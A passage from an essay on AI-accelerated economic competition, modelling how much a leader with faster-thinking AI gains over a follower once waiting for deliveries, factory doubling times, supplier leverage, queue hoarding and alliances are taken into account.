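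A follower with its own fast AI would be in a much better position. If copying a product takes people a time *C*, and the leader and follower work *S*<sub>L</sub> and *S*<sub>F</sub> times as fast as people, then by the time the follower has finished, the leader has moved ahead by

*C* × *S*<sub>L</sub> / *S*<sub>F</sub>

of ordinary progress. The table takes *C* as one year and a leader that thinks 100 times faster than people. In the last column, half of the work on both sides is waiting for deliveries, tests and machines, so Amdahl's law limits both.

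| Follower's thinking speed | Leader's progress, if the work is all thinking | Leader's progress, if half is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 years | 2 years |
| 20 times human | 5 years | 1.04 years |
| 100 times human | 1 year | 1 year |

Waiting therefore removes most of the advantage of thinking faster. A follower whose AI is five times slower is almost level with the leader if both spend half their time waiting at the start. It may do even better, because it knows the product works and can skip the leader's failed experiments.

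This argument is weaker if the leader's AI is also much smarter. It might find designs that require little waiting, or make products that the follower's AI could not understand even after taking them apart. In Forethought's scenario of large, rapid AI progress from software alone, an AI six months behind would be far less capable.

The outcome then depends on whether the burst of software progress ends before industrial growth begins. If it does, the follower may get equally good AI six months later. If the leader's industry doubles every year, it will be only 1.4 times as large by then. If the leader is already building advanced factories that double every month, it will be 64 times as large. The current evidence favours the slower case, because nobody has shown that industry could double in a month soon after AI became capable enough to run it. But very capable AI might invent ways to do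 this during the six months.

Existing companies could also help the follower. A leader would build chips much faster with ASML's cooperation, but ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the follower instead. The leader could try to buy the company, hire its staff or order from its suppliers, but all of these would take time, and a short lead gives ASML more reason to wait.

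### What a leader can do while it waits

A leader can use its head start to make others wait longer. If a supplier finishes 10 transformers a month and the leader orders 90 before anyone else sees the need, everybody who orders afterwards waits nine extra months. A three-month lead in planning is enough to cause this delay. The follower could shorten its wait by buying places in the queue from other customers, or its government could order domestic suppliers to serve it first. A leader willing to break the law might also use its lead in cybersecurity to disrupt the follower's construction.

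Alliances could change the balance faster than new factories. A country with a quarter of world output would need at least a year to double its industry, but it could pass half by allying with countries that produce more than another quarter. Within hours, AI could draft the treaties and work out what each partner wanted. Governments and parliaments would still take weeks or months to agree, and the follower could make its own offers.

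The leader can also plan the second wave of factories while builders work on the first. It can order machine tools early, train workers, and design experiments to run as soon as a laboratory has space. These preparations help most when they prevent a later delay.

Past a certain point, extra thinking adds little. Suppose the leader thinks 1,000 times faster than people and the follower 100 times faster, and both have just started building a factory that takes six months. The leader has 500 subjective years to think and the follower has 50. If working out the best way to run the factory takes 40 subjective years, the leader finishes in about two weeks and the follower in just under five months. Both have their plans before the factory is finished, so the leader gains nothing from being ten times faster.

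If they needed the same 40 years of thought before they could order the equipment, the leader would start building more than four months earlier. Thinking therefore helps most before a commitment that would be expensive to reverse. After that, it helps only where someone can still change the design, use existing machines better or prepare the next step.
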